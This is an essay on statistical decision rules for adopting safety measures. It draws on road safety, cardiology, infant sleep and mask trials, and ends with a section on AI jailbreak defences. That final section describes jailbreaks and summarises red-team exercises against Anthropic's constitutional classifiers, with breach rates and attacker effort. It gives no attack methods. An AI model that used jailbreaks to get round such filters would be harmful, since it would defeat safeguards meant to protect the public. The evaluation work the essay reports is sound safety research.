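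The rule also considers only which effects are possible, not how common they are. Its threshold of six is the one a company with a flat prior would use, so a company that follows it loses money on average if most safeguards have small effects. Manski's position allows for this, since he would use a credible prior if there were one. Minimax regret therefore suits a new kind of measure better than the latest in a long series of similar ones.

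### Catastrophic harm

Regret reflects the size of a loss, so even with equal weights on the two kinds of regret, the rule is more cautious when the harm could be a catastrophe. If one incident in a thousand costs 10 million dollars, for example, the threshold drops from six incidents to two. A company that wants more caution can give extra weight to the regret from missing a good safeguard. With the original costs and a weight of a little over five, it would adopt any safeguard with an estimated effect above zero. If the measure itself might cause a disaster, the extra weight should go on wrongful adoption, as in *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), which also lets the decision-maker collect more evidence before choosing.

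Weights don't help if the test provides almost no information about catastrophes. If one of the 40 incidents with the safeguard had cost 10 million dollars, the estimated net benefit would be a loss of about 10 million, whereas the same cost in one of the 52 incidents without it would produce a gain of about that size. A single incident would then determine whether a company following the estimate adopted the safeguard. The guarantee of 0.17 standard errors doesn't apply here because the estimate's distribution is far from a bell curve.

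The company would have to work from a range of possible effects instead. Ignoring ordinary incidents, suppose it thinks the safeguard could prevent or cause up to ten catastrophes per 10 million sessions. Each catastrophe per 10 million sessions costs an average of 10,000 dollars per 10,000 sessions, and the safeguard costs 30,000 dollars per 10,000 sessions. The largest possible gain is therefore 70,000 dollars and the largest possible loss is 130,000. If the company has to choose all or nothing, it rejects the safeguard because the possible loss is larger. If an engineer then persuades the managers that the safeguard could prevent up to 20 catastrophes, the largest possible gain rises to 170,000 dollars and the company adopts it, although nobody has claimed that such a success is likely.

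## Adopt now, or test first

A larger test serves a different purpose under each of the four rules. A company that follows the reliability-based rule needs the test before it can adopt a measure, but under the precautionary rule it may adopt the measure while the test is still running. Under minimax regret, the company makes the test large enough to keep its largest possible regret tolerable. Claxton, who argued that statistical significance should not decide adoption, uses uncertainty to work out how much a decision-maker should pay for more information.

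### What more evidence is worth

New evidence has value only if it might change a decision. With a flat prior, the company adopts the safeguard, and there is a 27 per cent chance that this is a mistake. If it is, the company loses an average of about 29,000 dollars per 10,000 sessions. Knowing the true effect would let the company avoid that loss, so the knowledge is worth the average loss multiplied by the chance of a mistake, or about 7,760 dollars per 10,000 sessions.

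Economists call this the expected value of perfect information. If the net benefit follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the formula is:

expected value of perfect information = *σ* × L(|*μ*| ÷ *σ*), where L(*z*) = φ(*z*) − *z* × Φ(−*z*)

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces the function L to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. The company's *μ* is 6 incidents and its *σ* is 9.6 incidents, so L is about 0.16 and the result is 1.55 incidents. Over ten million sessions, that comes to about 7.8 million dollars, the most that any research on the safeguard's effect could be worth.

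The figure depends on the prior, and is about 2.8 million for the manager with the sceptical prior. It also covers only the doubts the company has expressed as probabilities, and Griffin warns that this can give too much weight to whatever is easy to express that way.

A real test removes only some of the doubt. The company can calculate the test's worth, called the expected value of sample information, before running it. If the new test has a standard error of *s*, the expected net benefit after the test will vary around *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*² ÷ √(*σ*² + *s*²), which replaces *σ* in the formula. With 50,000 sessions per group, *s* is 4.3 and the new standard deviation is 8.8. The test is worth about 6,400 dollars for every 10,000 sessions that follow it, or 83 per cent of the value of perfect information.

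The company has to weigh this against the drawbacks of testing. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* considers two drawbacks of a further medical trial, the money spent on it and the delay in acting on its result. Suppose the company's service handles a million sessions a month and the safeguard will be useful for ten months. Staff can check only a tenth of the sessions closely enough to include them in a test, so a test with 50,000 sessions per group takes a month. The table shows the average gain from testing, compared with adopting the safeguard everywhere immediately and never testing it again. It leaves out the cost of running the test.

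| Sessions per group | Value per 10,000 later sessions (dollars) | Total gain if sessions outside the test have the safeguard meanwhile (dollars) | Total gain if they go without it (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 3.4 million | 2.9 million |
| 25,000 | 5,400 | 5.1 million | 3.7 million |
| 50,000 | 6,400 | 5.6 million | 2.9 million |
| 200,000 | 7,400 | 3.8 million | −7.0 million |

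A larger test gives a better answer but leaves fewer sessions to benefit from it. The largest test in the table would take four months, and if everyone else had to go without the safeguard in the meantime, the company would do better not to test at all.

The company doesn't have to fix the trial's size in advance. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* describes a trial that researchers review at intervals and can stop once even perfect information would be worth less than the cost of continuing.

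It may also be worth doing the cheapest research first. In an example from Griffin, a small observational study finds that a side effect hardly affects patients' quality of life, so a long trial of how often it occurs is unnecessary. The company might first check what its incidents actually cost. If each cost 500 dollars, the safeguard would have to prevent 60 incidents per 10,000 sessions to pay for itself. Only about 52 occur, so the company could reject the safeguard without another test.

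### Four choices instead of two

Health services have applied this reasoning to a wider set of options. NICE can approve a treatment, reject it, approve it while recommending further research alongside routine use, or restrict it to patients in a research programme (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013, *When Does NICE Recommend the Use of Health Technologies*). *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out when each option is best.

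The table shows the company's expected net benefit from each of the four choices, in millions of dollars over ten million sessions. The figures use the flat prior and the test with 50,000 sessions per group, and again exclude the cost of running the test.

| Choice | If the company pays for the safeguard as it uses it | If no test is possible after adoption | If the company pays for all ten months in advance |
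|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Adopt with further research | 35.6 | – | 31.2 |
| Use only in research | 32.9 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company pays for the safeguard as it uses it, it should adopt the safeguard and keep testing. Only the 50,000 sessions in the control group go without it, at an expected cost of 150,000 dollars, and the company can still drop the safeguard if the test result is bad.

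However, adoption can end testing. Once a health service pays for a drug, its maker has little reason to run another trial, doctors may think it unethical to withhold the drug from a control group, and patients who can get it anyway are unlikely to enrol. Similarly, once the company adopts the safeguard, large customers might refuse a product that has it switched off for some of their users. In that case, the company should use the safeguard only in the test for a month, even though it expects to gain from adopting it, because the evidence is worth 2.9 million dollars more than starting a month earlier.

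Costs that the company can't recover also favour waiting. In the last column, the vendor charges the same rate but wants the whole 30 million dollars in advance and gives no refunds. Once the company has paid, it would save nothing by dropping the safeguard, so it would do so only if the test suggested that the safeguard increased incidents. Testing after the purchase would therefore seldom change what the company does, and it would come too late to prevent a bad investment, as a test beforehand can.

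In medicine, irrecoverable costs include a treatment's early losses as well as buildings and equipment. Claxton and colleagues point out that most new treatments cost more at first than they return in health, and that later benefits make up the difference only gradually. Whether this favours waiting depends on the disease. A patient with a chronic condition can often start treatment later, when doctors know more, but a patient with an acute one can't.

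It is right to reject a measure without research when it looks poor and no study could plausibly be worth its cost. A health service should approve even a treatment that it expects to be poor value if the evidence it needs will come only from widespread use, as with rare side effects, and is worth more than the expected loss in the meantime.

The sceptical manager would not adopt the safeguard on the present evidence. But even this manager would expect to gain about 900,000 dollars, before the cost of the test, by restricting the safeguard to a test with 50,000 sessions per group. People with different priors may therefore still agree to run a test. If adoption would rule out testing, or if the company had to pay in advance, both managers would use the safeguard only in research.

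### Will the research take place?

Withholding a measure until the evidence arrives makes sense only if somebody is going to produce the evidence. Griffin and her colleagues at York give a formula for a health service that can approve or reject a drug but can't order a trial. In the simplest case, approval puts an end to research, and the gain from approving now is:

*B* × [*N*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *N*₂] − *p* × *V* × *N*₂

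*B* is the drug's expected net benefit per patient, and *V* is the value per patient of the research. *N*₁ is the number of patients treated before the research would produce results, *N*₂ is the number treated afterwards, and *p* is the probability that the research will happen if the service withholds approval.

They illustrate this with an ovarian cancer drug that costs 25,000 pounds per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health or the equivalent). The service is willing to pay up to 30,000. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a trial that reports in two years, the service should wait. If the trial would take four and a half years, the service should approve the drug at once, even if the trial is almost certain to go ahead. A 3 per cent cut in the total cost would also justify immediate approval when the trial takes two years. These calculations assume that the research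 would remove all uncertainty, so they overstate the case for waiting.

When a health service reasons this way, a manufacturer has to offer better evidence or a lower price. The University of York says its work contributed to an increase in the number of discount schemes that drug companies offer during NICE appraisals, from 30 between 2007 and 2014 to 214 since then.

If adopting a safeguard would rule out testing it, the company should hold it back only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the test will happen. That figure assumes that the company would never adopt the safeguard without a test. If it would adopt the safeguard after a month even without a test, it only needs to be slightly more than 50 per cent sure. A company that announces a test should therefore set a date on which it will decide with or without the results.

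### When something can't be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic account of irreversible choices in 1974, using the example of wilderness. A developer who builds on the land can't restore it, but one who waits can still build later and use what people have learned in the meantime. Waiting therefore has an option value, which the developer loses by building. Building early is worthwhile only if its expected benefits exceed its costs by enough to make up for that loss.

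Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice keeps the other one available, which may mean adopting a safety measure now or waiting. Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them. There is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it will do 30 million dollars of harm. Otherwise publishing it will bring benefits of 10 million. Publishing now therefore has an expected value of 2 million. The safety measure is to hold the weights back for a year of testing, which will show whether the model is dangerous but will reduce any benefits by a tenth. The developer will then publish only if the model is safe, so holding the weights back has an expected value of 7.2 million.

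The comparison changes if the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose the developer runs the model on its own servers and would discover any danger within a year, after 3 million dollars of harm. Releasing the model at once is then worth 7.4 million dollars, slightly more than waiting.

Option value counts against adopting a measure early when the measure can't be undone, as with the safeguard paid for in advance. Sometimes the harm can't be undone either. For example, a non-refundable safeguard might protect customers' private records, which would stay public once leaked. The company then has to compare what it may lose by buying too early with the harm that may occur if it buys too late.

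A temporary measure can avoid the dilemma. If the vendor rented out the safeguard for the month of the test, the company could protect its users without committing to it. In the example with payment in advance, the company should be willing to pay up to 2.7 million dollars more than the normal charge for that month, or nearly double.

### Adopting in stages

Slow adoption can itself be a safety measure. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely:

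odds of a disaster after *t* quiet years = initial odds × e^(−*λt*)

The numerical example starts with a 20 per cent probability that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so *λ* is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 per cent.

A planner who wants the best outcome for society lets a sector adopt a new technology once the sector's immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when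 the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 per cent.

Faster progress lengthens the wait because a more capable technology does more damage and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This applies only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. In less dangerous sectors, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that these parameters are very uncertain, so the timescales are only illustrative.

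They also find that private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may adopt freely while the most dangerous ones must wait until the risk has fallen.

In the main model, people learn simply because time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted. But some harms come to light only through use, so nobody learns about them by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case to future research, but it strengthens the argument for starting early in a few places where the harm would be small and reversible.

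The company can use a staged rollout instead of a separate test if software can count incidents in every session. Suppose the company installs the safeguard but withholds it from a random 5 per cent of one month's sessions. The standard error of the estimated effect is 3.3 incidents per 10,000 sessions, compared with 4.3 in the test with 50,000 sessions per group. The expected cost of going without the safeguard is still 150,000 dollars. The sceptical manager would prefer to start with the safeguard in a random tenth of sessions, which gives a standard error of 2.1. The manager expects this approach to lose about 170,000 dollars.

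The company must choose the sessions at random. If it started with the users who had recently suffered the most incidents, regression to the mean would distort the result.

### Which facts settle the choice

Claxton and colleagues reduce the decision to a checklist of seven questions. Is the measure expected to be worth its cost? Are there significant costs that can't be recovered? Does more research seem worthwhile? Is that research possible with approval, or without it? Will other uncertainties, such as the price, be resolved over time? Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs? Are the benefits of approval greater than what would be lost by approving, including evidence?

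The value of testing depends on how long the company will use the safeguard. If adoption rules out testing, delaying adoption for a one-month test is worthwhile only if the safeguard will be useful for at least five and a half months in all. If the company replaces its product after three months, waiting for the test costs it about 1.6 million dollars on average. Testing alongside adoption would still gain it about 1.1 million dollars in that case, but the test would be worthless if the product lasted only a month.

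AI developers that replace their models every few months often face this difficulty, because a result for one model may not hold for the next. A test is worth more if its result also applies to later models. Griffin and colleagues note that research on an existing treatment also helps doctors judge later ones, a benefit that a calculation for a single product leaves out. But Claxton and colleagues suggest that if a much cheaper or better product is about to appear, it may be best to approve a worthwhile measure now and decide later what research to do.

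The decision also depends on how much of the price the company has to pay in advance. Suppose the safeguard will last ten months and the company can test it after adoption. It should adopt at once and keep testing if it has to pay less than about half the price in advance. If it has to pay more, it should wait for the result of the one-month test before buying.

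## What past decisions show about each rule

People who defend a rule often point to past decisions, because the company's example can't show whether rejecting useful measures or adopting harmful ones does more damage in practice.

### Right turn on red

In the 1970s many American states had to decide whether to lift a safety measure, the ban on turning right at a red light. Allowing the turn would save fuel, which mattered more after the 1973 oil crisis. Virginia already allowed it at the 8.6 per cent of traffic-light approaches that had a sign permitting it. In 1975 the state legislature asked for a study of whether to keep, drop or change this rule.

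*Right Turn on Red* (Parker, Jordan and colleagues, 1976) compared crashes at 20 intersections in the year before and the year after the signs went up. The table adds 95 per cent intervals, calculated by assuming the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

| | Year before | Year after | Change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 308 | 337 | +9% | −6% to +28% |
| Crashes with injuries | 43 | 60 | +40% | −6% to +106% |
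| Crashes with property damage only | 265 | 277 | +5% | −12% to +24% |

Traffic had grown, so the crash rate rose by only 4 per cent. None of the increases was statistically significant, and the state's highway and safety officials told the governor that they saw "no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians". They recommended allowing the turn everywhere unless a sign prohibited it, and the law changed in January 1977.

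The study had little chance of finding a hazard. Its total included crashes of every kind and would have had to rise by about 50 for the increase to be statistically significant. Local engineers had also put the signs at intersections they considered relatively safe, and Parker and colleagues warned against applying the results to other kinds of intersection.

In *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents*, Preusser, Leaf and colleagues (1981) searched 123,530 pedestrian and 64,296 bicycle accident records for cases in which a vehicle turning right at a traffic light had hit someone, because the hazard was most likely to appear there. The table shows the average number of these accidents per year before and after each place adopted the general rule.

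| | Pedestrians before | Pedestrians after | Cyclists before | Cyclists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State, outside New York City | 114 | 163 | 98 | 180 |
| Ohio | 91 | 159 | 42 | 78 |
| Wisconsin | 45 | 85 | 27 | 48 |
| New Orleans | 13 | 26 | – | – |

The estimated increase ranged from 43 to 107 per cent for pedestrians and from 72 to 123 per cent for cyclists. The law had changed on three dates, and these accidents rose each time. Accidents involving other manoeuvres at traffic lights showed no comparable rise. Typically, a driver was looking left for a gap in the traffic and hit someone coming from the right.

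The problem was small in absolute terms. Vehicles turning right on red accounted for 1 to 3 per cent of all pedestrian or bicycle accidents, and few people died in them. Statistics Done Wrong's *Statistical power and underpowered statistics* goes further than this evidence when it describes increases of up to 100 per cent in collisions and says that misread studies "cost lives". The large percentages apply only to right-turn accidents.

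The case is well known partly because of Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher who complained in 1982 about how little his field had learned. Hauer (1983) called testing every study for significance "a self-inflicted learning disability", because road-safety knowledge has to accumulate from small, noisy experiments. In *The harm done by tests of significance* (2004), he compares testing each study separately to "trying to sink a battleship by firing lead shot".

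Slides published by UTTRI (2018), a transport research institute at the University of Toronto, list four more studies of right turn on red. The expected numbers of crashes without the change were 19, 287, 74 and 81, and the actual numbers with it were 24, 313, 92 and 87. None of these increases is significant on its own if the expected figures are as uncertain as ordinary counts. Adding Virginia's crashes gives totals of 769 without the change and 853 with it, a rise of 11 per cent with an interval from 1 to 22 per cent. Adjusting Virginia's figures for its extra traffic lowers the rise to 9 per cent, and the interval then just includes zero. The pooled results make a hazard look much more likely than any single study does, but they don't prove there is one.

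The same slides show that engineers still disagree in this way. Two studies examined the 28 zones where New York City lowered speed limits between 2011 and 2016. One estimated that casualties fell by 6 per cent, with an interval from a 23 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise, and reported no significant reduction. The other estimated a 9 per cent fall, with an interval from a 1 per cent to a 17 per cent fall, and concluded that the zones were effective and cost-effective.

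Under the reliability-based rule, Virginia's officials would keep the ban only if they had reliable evidence that lifting it was dangerous. If they had instead required reliable evidence that lifting it was safe, they would have kept it, because the same data did not rule out a doubling of injury crashes. Harshman (2004) argues in *Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways* that researchers should have to meet the same standard of evidence for a claim of "no difference" as for a claim of a difference.

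A precautionary official would have kept the existing signs and given up most of the extra fuel savings. An official using minimax regret would probably have chosen something in between, perhaps allowing the turn at some of the less safe intersections, because its effect there was only partly identified.

Under the expected-value rule, the officials would have had to weigh the estimated rise in crashes against the savings, whether or not the rise was statistically significant. Parker and colleagues valued the time saved under the general rule at 9.4 million dollars a year and the fuel at 1.7 million. They counted only 0.4 million dollars for crashes, based on the damage in the ten crashes that definitely involved a turn on red, scaled up to the state. Scaling up the whole rise at the 20 intersections in the same way gives 1.7 million dollars in extra damage and about 3,100 more injury crashes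 a year. The change would then have been worthwhile only if an injury crash cost less than about 3,000 dollars.

That estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic. At most two of the 60 injury crashes involved a turn on red, so most of the rise must have had other causes, unless the police reports were wrong. Counting only those two raises the break-even cost to about 28,000 dollars.

Later evidence makes the decision look even better. The increases that Preusser and colleagues found come to about 12 extra accidents a year per million people, or about 60 a year in a state of five million, roughly Virginia's population. On Virginia's own estimate of the savings, allowing the turn was worthwhile unless these accidents cost more than about $185,000 each. This calculation leaves out extra collisions between vehicles, and it weighs injuries to pedestrians against time saved by people in cars.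 Preusser and colleagues did not judge whether the rule was worth having overall. Parker (1978), in *The Impact of General Permissive Right and Left Turn on Red*, reported 75 accidents involving the turn in Virginia in 1977 and 3.6 million gallons of fuel saved, and recommended no change.

Hauer's criticism of Virginia's reasoning holds even if the decision was right. Virginia treated a poorly measured hazard as no hazard, so it never considered how much harm the savings would justify.

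### Heart drugs after a heart attack

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths, although no large trial had tested whether they did so.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took patients whose extra heartbeats had responded to encainide or flecainide and randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but caused 48 more deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95 per cent interval from about 25 to 72.

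Before CAST, a doctor following the expected-value rule had to rely mostly on a prior. Suppose the doctor saw a 90 per cent chance that the drugs would save ten lives per 1,000 patients and a 10 per cent chance that they would do as much harm as CAST later found. The doctor should have expected to save about four lives per 1,000 and prescribed the drugs. With an 80 per cent chance of benefit and a 20 per cent chance of harm, the doctor should have expected to lose between one and two lives per 1,000 and not prescribed them. A prior that left out serious harm would have favoured the drugs at any level of confidence in the theory. With either the 90 or the 80 per cent prior, a trial would have been very valuable because so many patients were at risk.

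The reliability-based rule would have kept the drugs out of routine use if it had required reliable evidence that they reduced deaths. Reliable evidence already showed that they suppressed extra beats, so a regulator who accepted that as a substitute would have allowed them. Of the four cases, this one is probably the best argument for strict standards.

The precautionary principle could support either giving antiarrhythmic drugs or withholding them. Sudden death is so serious and irreversible that the risk of it seemed to justify treatment without proof, but the drugs could also cause sudden death. Under minimax regret, a doctor who thought the largest possible benefit and the largest possible harm were equal should have treated half the patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did this, choosing the half at random.

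### Infant sleeping position

For decades, childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly for fear that a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, found this advice in books published between 1943 and 1988 and compared it with the studies available at each date.

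Most of these studies compared babies who had died suddenly with similar babies who had not. Pooling the studies available by 1970 gives odds of sudden death 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those on their backs (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 7.47), but nobody pooled them at the time. Britain did not run a national campaign for back sleeping until 1991. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

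Under the expected-value rule, even a sceptic should have changed the advice in 1970, because doing so would have had almost no downside. Suppose the sceptic's prior for the log odds ratio was centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated odds ratio of 2.93 would then shrink to about 1.75, still a large increase in the risk of death. Minimax regret leads to the same decision, because the estimate is far above any plausible break-even point.

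The outcome of the reliability-based rule would have depended on how much certainty it required. The pooled result was statistically significant, so a significance test would have changed the advice in 1970. A panel that required high-certainty evidence would have waited much longer, since observational studies start with a low grade and few parents would let researchers randomly assign how their baby slept. A precautionary adviser would have had to weigh a measured association with death against an untested theory about choking. If both counted as threats that justified action, the precautionary rule would have given no answer.

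The estimate of lives lost depends on hindsight. In 1970 the lower end of the confidence interval was only just above 1, and an adviser who changed national guidance on every association of that strength would sometimes have been wrong. But even less evidence supported the old advice, and no rule that compared the evidence for the two positions would have led to recommending front sleeping.

### Face masks

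The dispute about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic was largely about how to read a confidence interval that includes zero effect. In spring 2020, the Danish trial DANMASK-19 randomly assigned about 6,000 adults to receive either surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, or neither. *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures* (Bundgaard et al., 2021) reported that 42 people in the mask group (1.8 per cent) and 53 in the control group (2.1 per cent) became infected within a month. The confidence interval ran from a 46 per cent reduction in infection to a 23 per cent increase.

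The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, and called the result inconclusive about smaller effects. Some commentators nevertheless cited the trial as proof that masks don't work. It also measured only whether masks protected the wearer, not other people.

A larger trial in Bangladesh randomly assigned 600 villages, with more than 340,000 adults, to either a campaign that gave out and promoted masks or no campaign. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2022) reports that the campaign raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. Symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test fell by about 9 per cent, with an interval from an 18 per cent reduction to no effect.

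Uneven enrolment may be a bigger problem here than the interval. Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial in Bangladesh*, pointed out that the two groups had nearly the same number of confirmed cases, 1,086 with the campaign and 1,106 without. The rates differed mainly because the staff, who knew which villages had the campaign, had enrolled more people there. If the extra people were healthier than average, enrolment could account for much of the apparent benefit.

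Given the Danish evidence, the expected-value rule favoured recommending masks if they were cheap. Suppose masks cost ten dollars a person for the month and, going by the trial's figures, prevented about 3.5 infections per 1,000 people. Each infection prevented would then cost about 3,000 dollars, before counting any protection for others. A prior centred on no effect would raise that figure, and one based on laboratory studies of how masks filter droplets might lower it. Minimax regret would also have favoured masks if preventing an infection was worth more than 3,000 dollars.

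A health authority that required a significant result would not have recommended masks after the DANMASK-19 trial, and would have faced a borderline case after the Bangladesh trial. In *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (2020), published before either trial had reported, Greenhalgh and colleagues argued on precautionary grounds that masks could save many lives with little downside, so governments should not wait for proof. Critics replied that masks might make people careless about keeping their distance, but neither trial found clear evidence of a harm large enough to offset a substantial benefit.

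Later evidence hasn't settled whether any of these answers was right. A 2023 Cochrane review pooled trials of masks against respiratory infections and gave a confidence interval from 16 per cent fewer illnesses to 9 per cent more. After newspapers reported that masks had failed, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, said they had misread an inconclusive result. Unlike right turn on red, masks have never had a study large and clean enough to show who was mistaken.

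### Thresholds that vary with the disease

The harm from each kind of mistake varied enormously across the cases so far. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) included such differences in a calculation for drug approval. They estimated the harm of approving an ineffective drug, which exposes patients to side effects, and of rejecting an effective one, which leaves patients with the disease. They based these estimates on figures for the burden of each disease in the United States, then looked for the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

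| | Chance that an ineffective drug passes |
|---|---|
| Usual standard | 2.5 per cent |
| Best threshold for pancreatic cancer | 23.9 to 27.8 per cent |
| Best threshold for prostate cancer | 1.2 to 1.5 per cent |

Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, so a patient loses little by trying a drug that turns out not to work. Many men live with prostate cancer for years, so side effects matter more. The usual standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

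This is the expected-value rule expressed as a significance threshold, and it is the opposite of Hill's proposal to require more confidence when the stakes are higher. When a disease is deadlier, missing a good drug is worse, so the rule lowers the standard of evidence. The calculation treats the supply of candidate drugs as fixed, so it leaves out the companies that a stricter threshold would deter. It also assumes the side effects are roughly known. CAST's patients also faced a serious risk of death, but a lenient threshold would have helped them only if the trial counted deaths.

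### What chosen cases can't show

Writers remember these decisions because someone made a mistake or was accused of one. They rarely write about a rule that worked, such as a significance test that prevented the adoption of an ineffective road sign. A collection of famous errors therefore can't show how often a rule fails, or whether another rule would have done better over many decisions.

The company's long series of safeguards shows how misleading such a collection can be. Suppose the company tests 100 safeguards whose true effects have a standard deviation of 5 incidents. About 12 prevent more than the six incidents needed to pay for themselves. A significance test misses about ten of those 12, and a critic could cite all ten as examples of the harm that significance tests do. If the company instead adopts every safeguard whose raw estimate exceeds six, it adopts about 29, of which 22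 don't pay for themselves. A defender of significance tests could cite those. The company loses far less money by using the significance test than by using the raw estimates, but neither set of examples would show this.

The two kinds of error also differ in how easily people discover them. Once a measure is in use, its failures may show up in accident records, as they did after states changed their traffic laws. When an authority rejects a measure, usually nobody collects further data on it, so a missed benefit stays hidden. Past cases are therefore likely to understate the harm done by strict rules. But when a measure does slight harm everywhere, that harm can also go unnoticed for years. Without a trial, doctors might never have linked the heart drugs to the deaths, since their patients were already at risk.

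A record of every measure an organisation considered, including those it rejected, would provide better evidence. The record would need to contain the evidence available at the time of each decision and the result of a later study large enough to show the measure's true effect. Researchers could then apply each rule to the early evidence and add up what following it would have gained or lost. The organisation would also need to retest a random sample of the rejected measures, because mistaken rejections would otherwise go unnoticed.

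Parts of such a record exist. The Bing experiments include failures as well as successes, though they concern a search engine. In medicine, *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic et al., 2012) examined complete series of publicly funded trials, both published and unpublished. New treatments were on average slightly better than established ones, but researchers could not tell in advance which new treatments would be better. This suggests that a prior centred near zero is reasonable for treatments that reach a trial.

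Inconclusive results are common in medical trials. Statistics Done Wrong reports that 27 per cent of randomised trials published in leading medical journals between 1975 and 1990 had negative results, and that 64 per cent of the negative trials were too small to detect even a 50 per cent difference between treatments. Some of those treatments must have worked, but nobody can say how many without testing them again.

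## How well the effects of AI safety measures are known

AI developers also test their safeguards, and often report effects far larger than the 23 per cent reduction in the company's example. When effects are that large, chance is seldom the main concern. It is harder to tell whether a safeguard that stops test attacks on the current model will also stop real attackers or protect the next model.

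### Filters that block dangerous requests

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that an AI model gives help it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that Anthropic built for its Claude models against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two extra AI models, called classifiers, check each conversation. One reads the user's request and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears, and either can stop the exchange.

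Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

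The researchers ran an automated test of a second, less strict version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, of kinds they had kept out of the training data. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The human attackers never tried this version, so the best evidence of protection and the small rise in refusals come from different systems.

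An increase of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. The comparison used the same conversations with and without the classifiers, and adding a filter should almost never turn a refusal into an answer, so an analyst can count the 19 as extra refusals. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.55 points, which excludes zero. If the analyst instead treated the two refusal rates as coming from separate samples, the increase would not be statistically significant as long as Claude already refused more than about 38 of the conversations without the classifiers. A developer that ignored the increase for that reason would be repeating Virginia's mistake, this time with a drawback of a safety measure.

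*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later designs. The newest checks the model's internal activity in every conversation, which uses very little compute, and passes about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a classifier that assesses the request and answer together. Paid attackers again tried to break each design. The table counts an attack as a serious breach if it extracted answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. The intervals assume that breaches follow a Poisson distribution.

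| Design | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts (95 per cent interval) | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073 per cent |
| One classifier reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038 per cent |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036 per cent |
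| Check of internal activity first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050 per cent |

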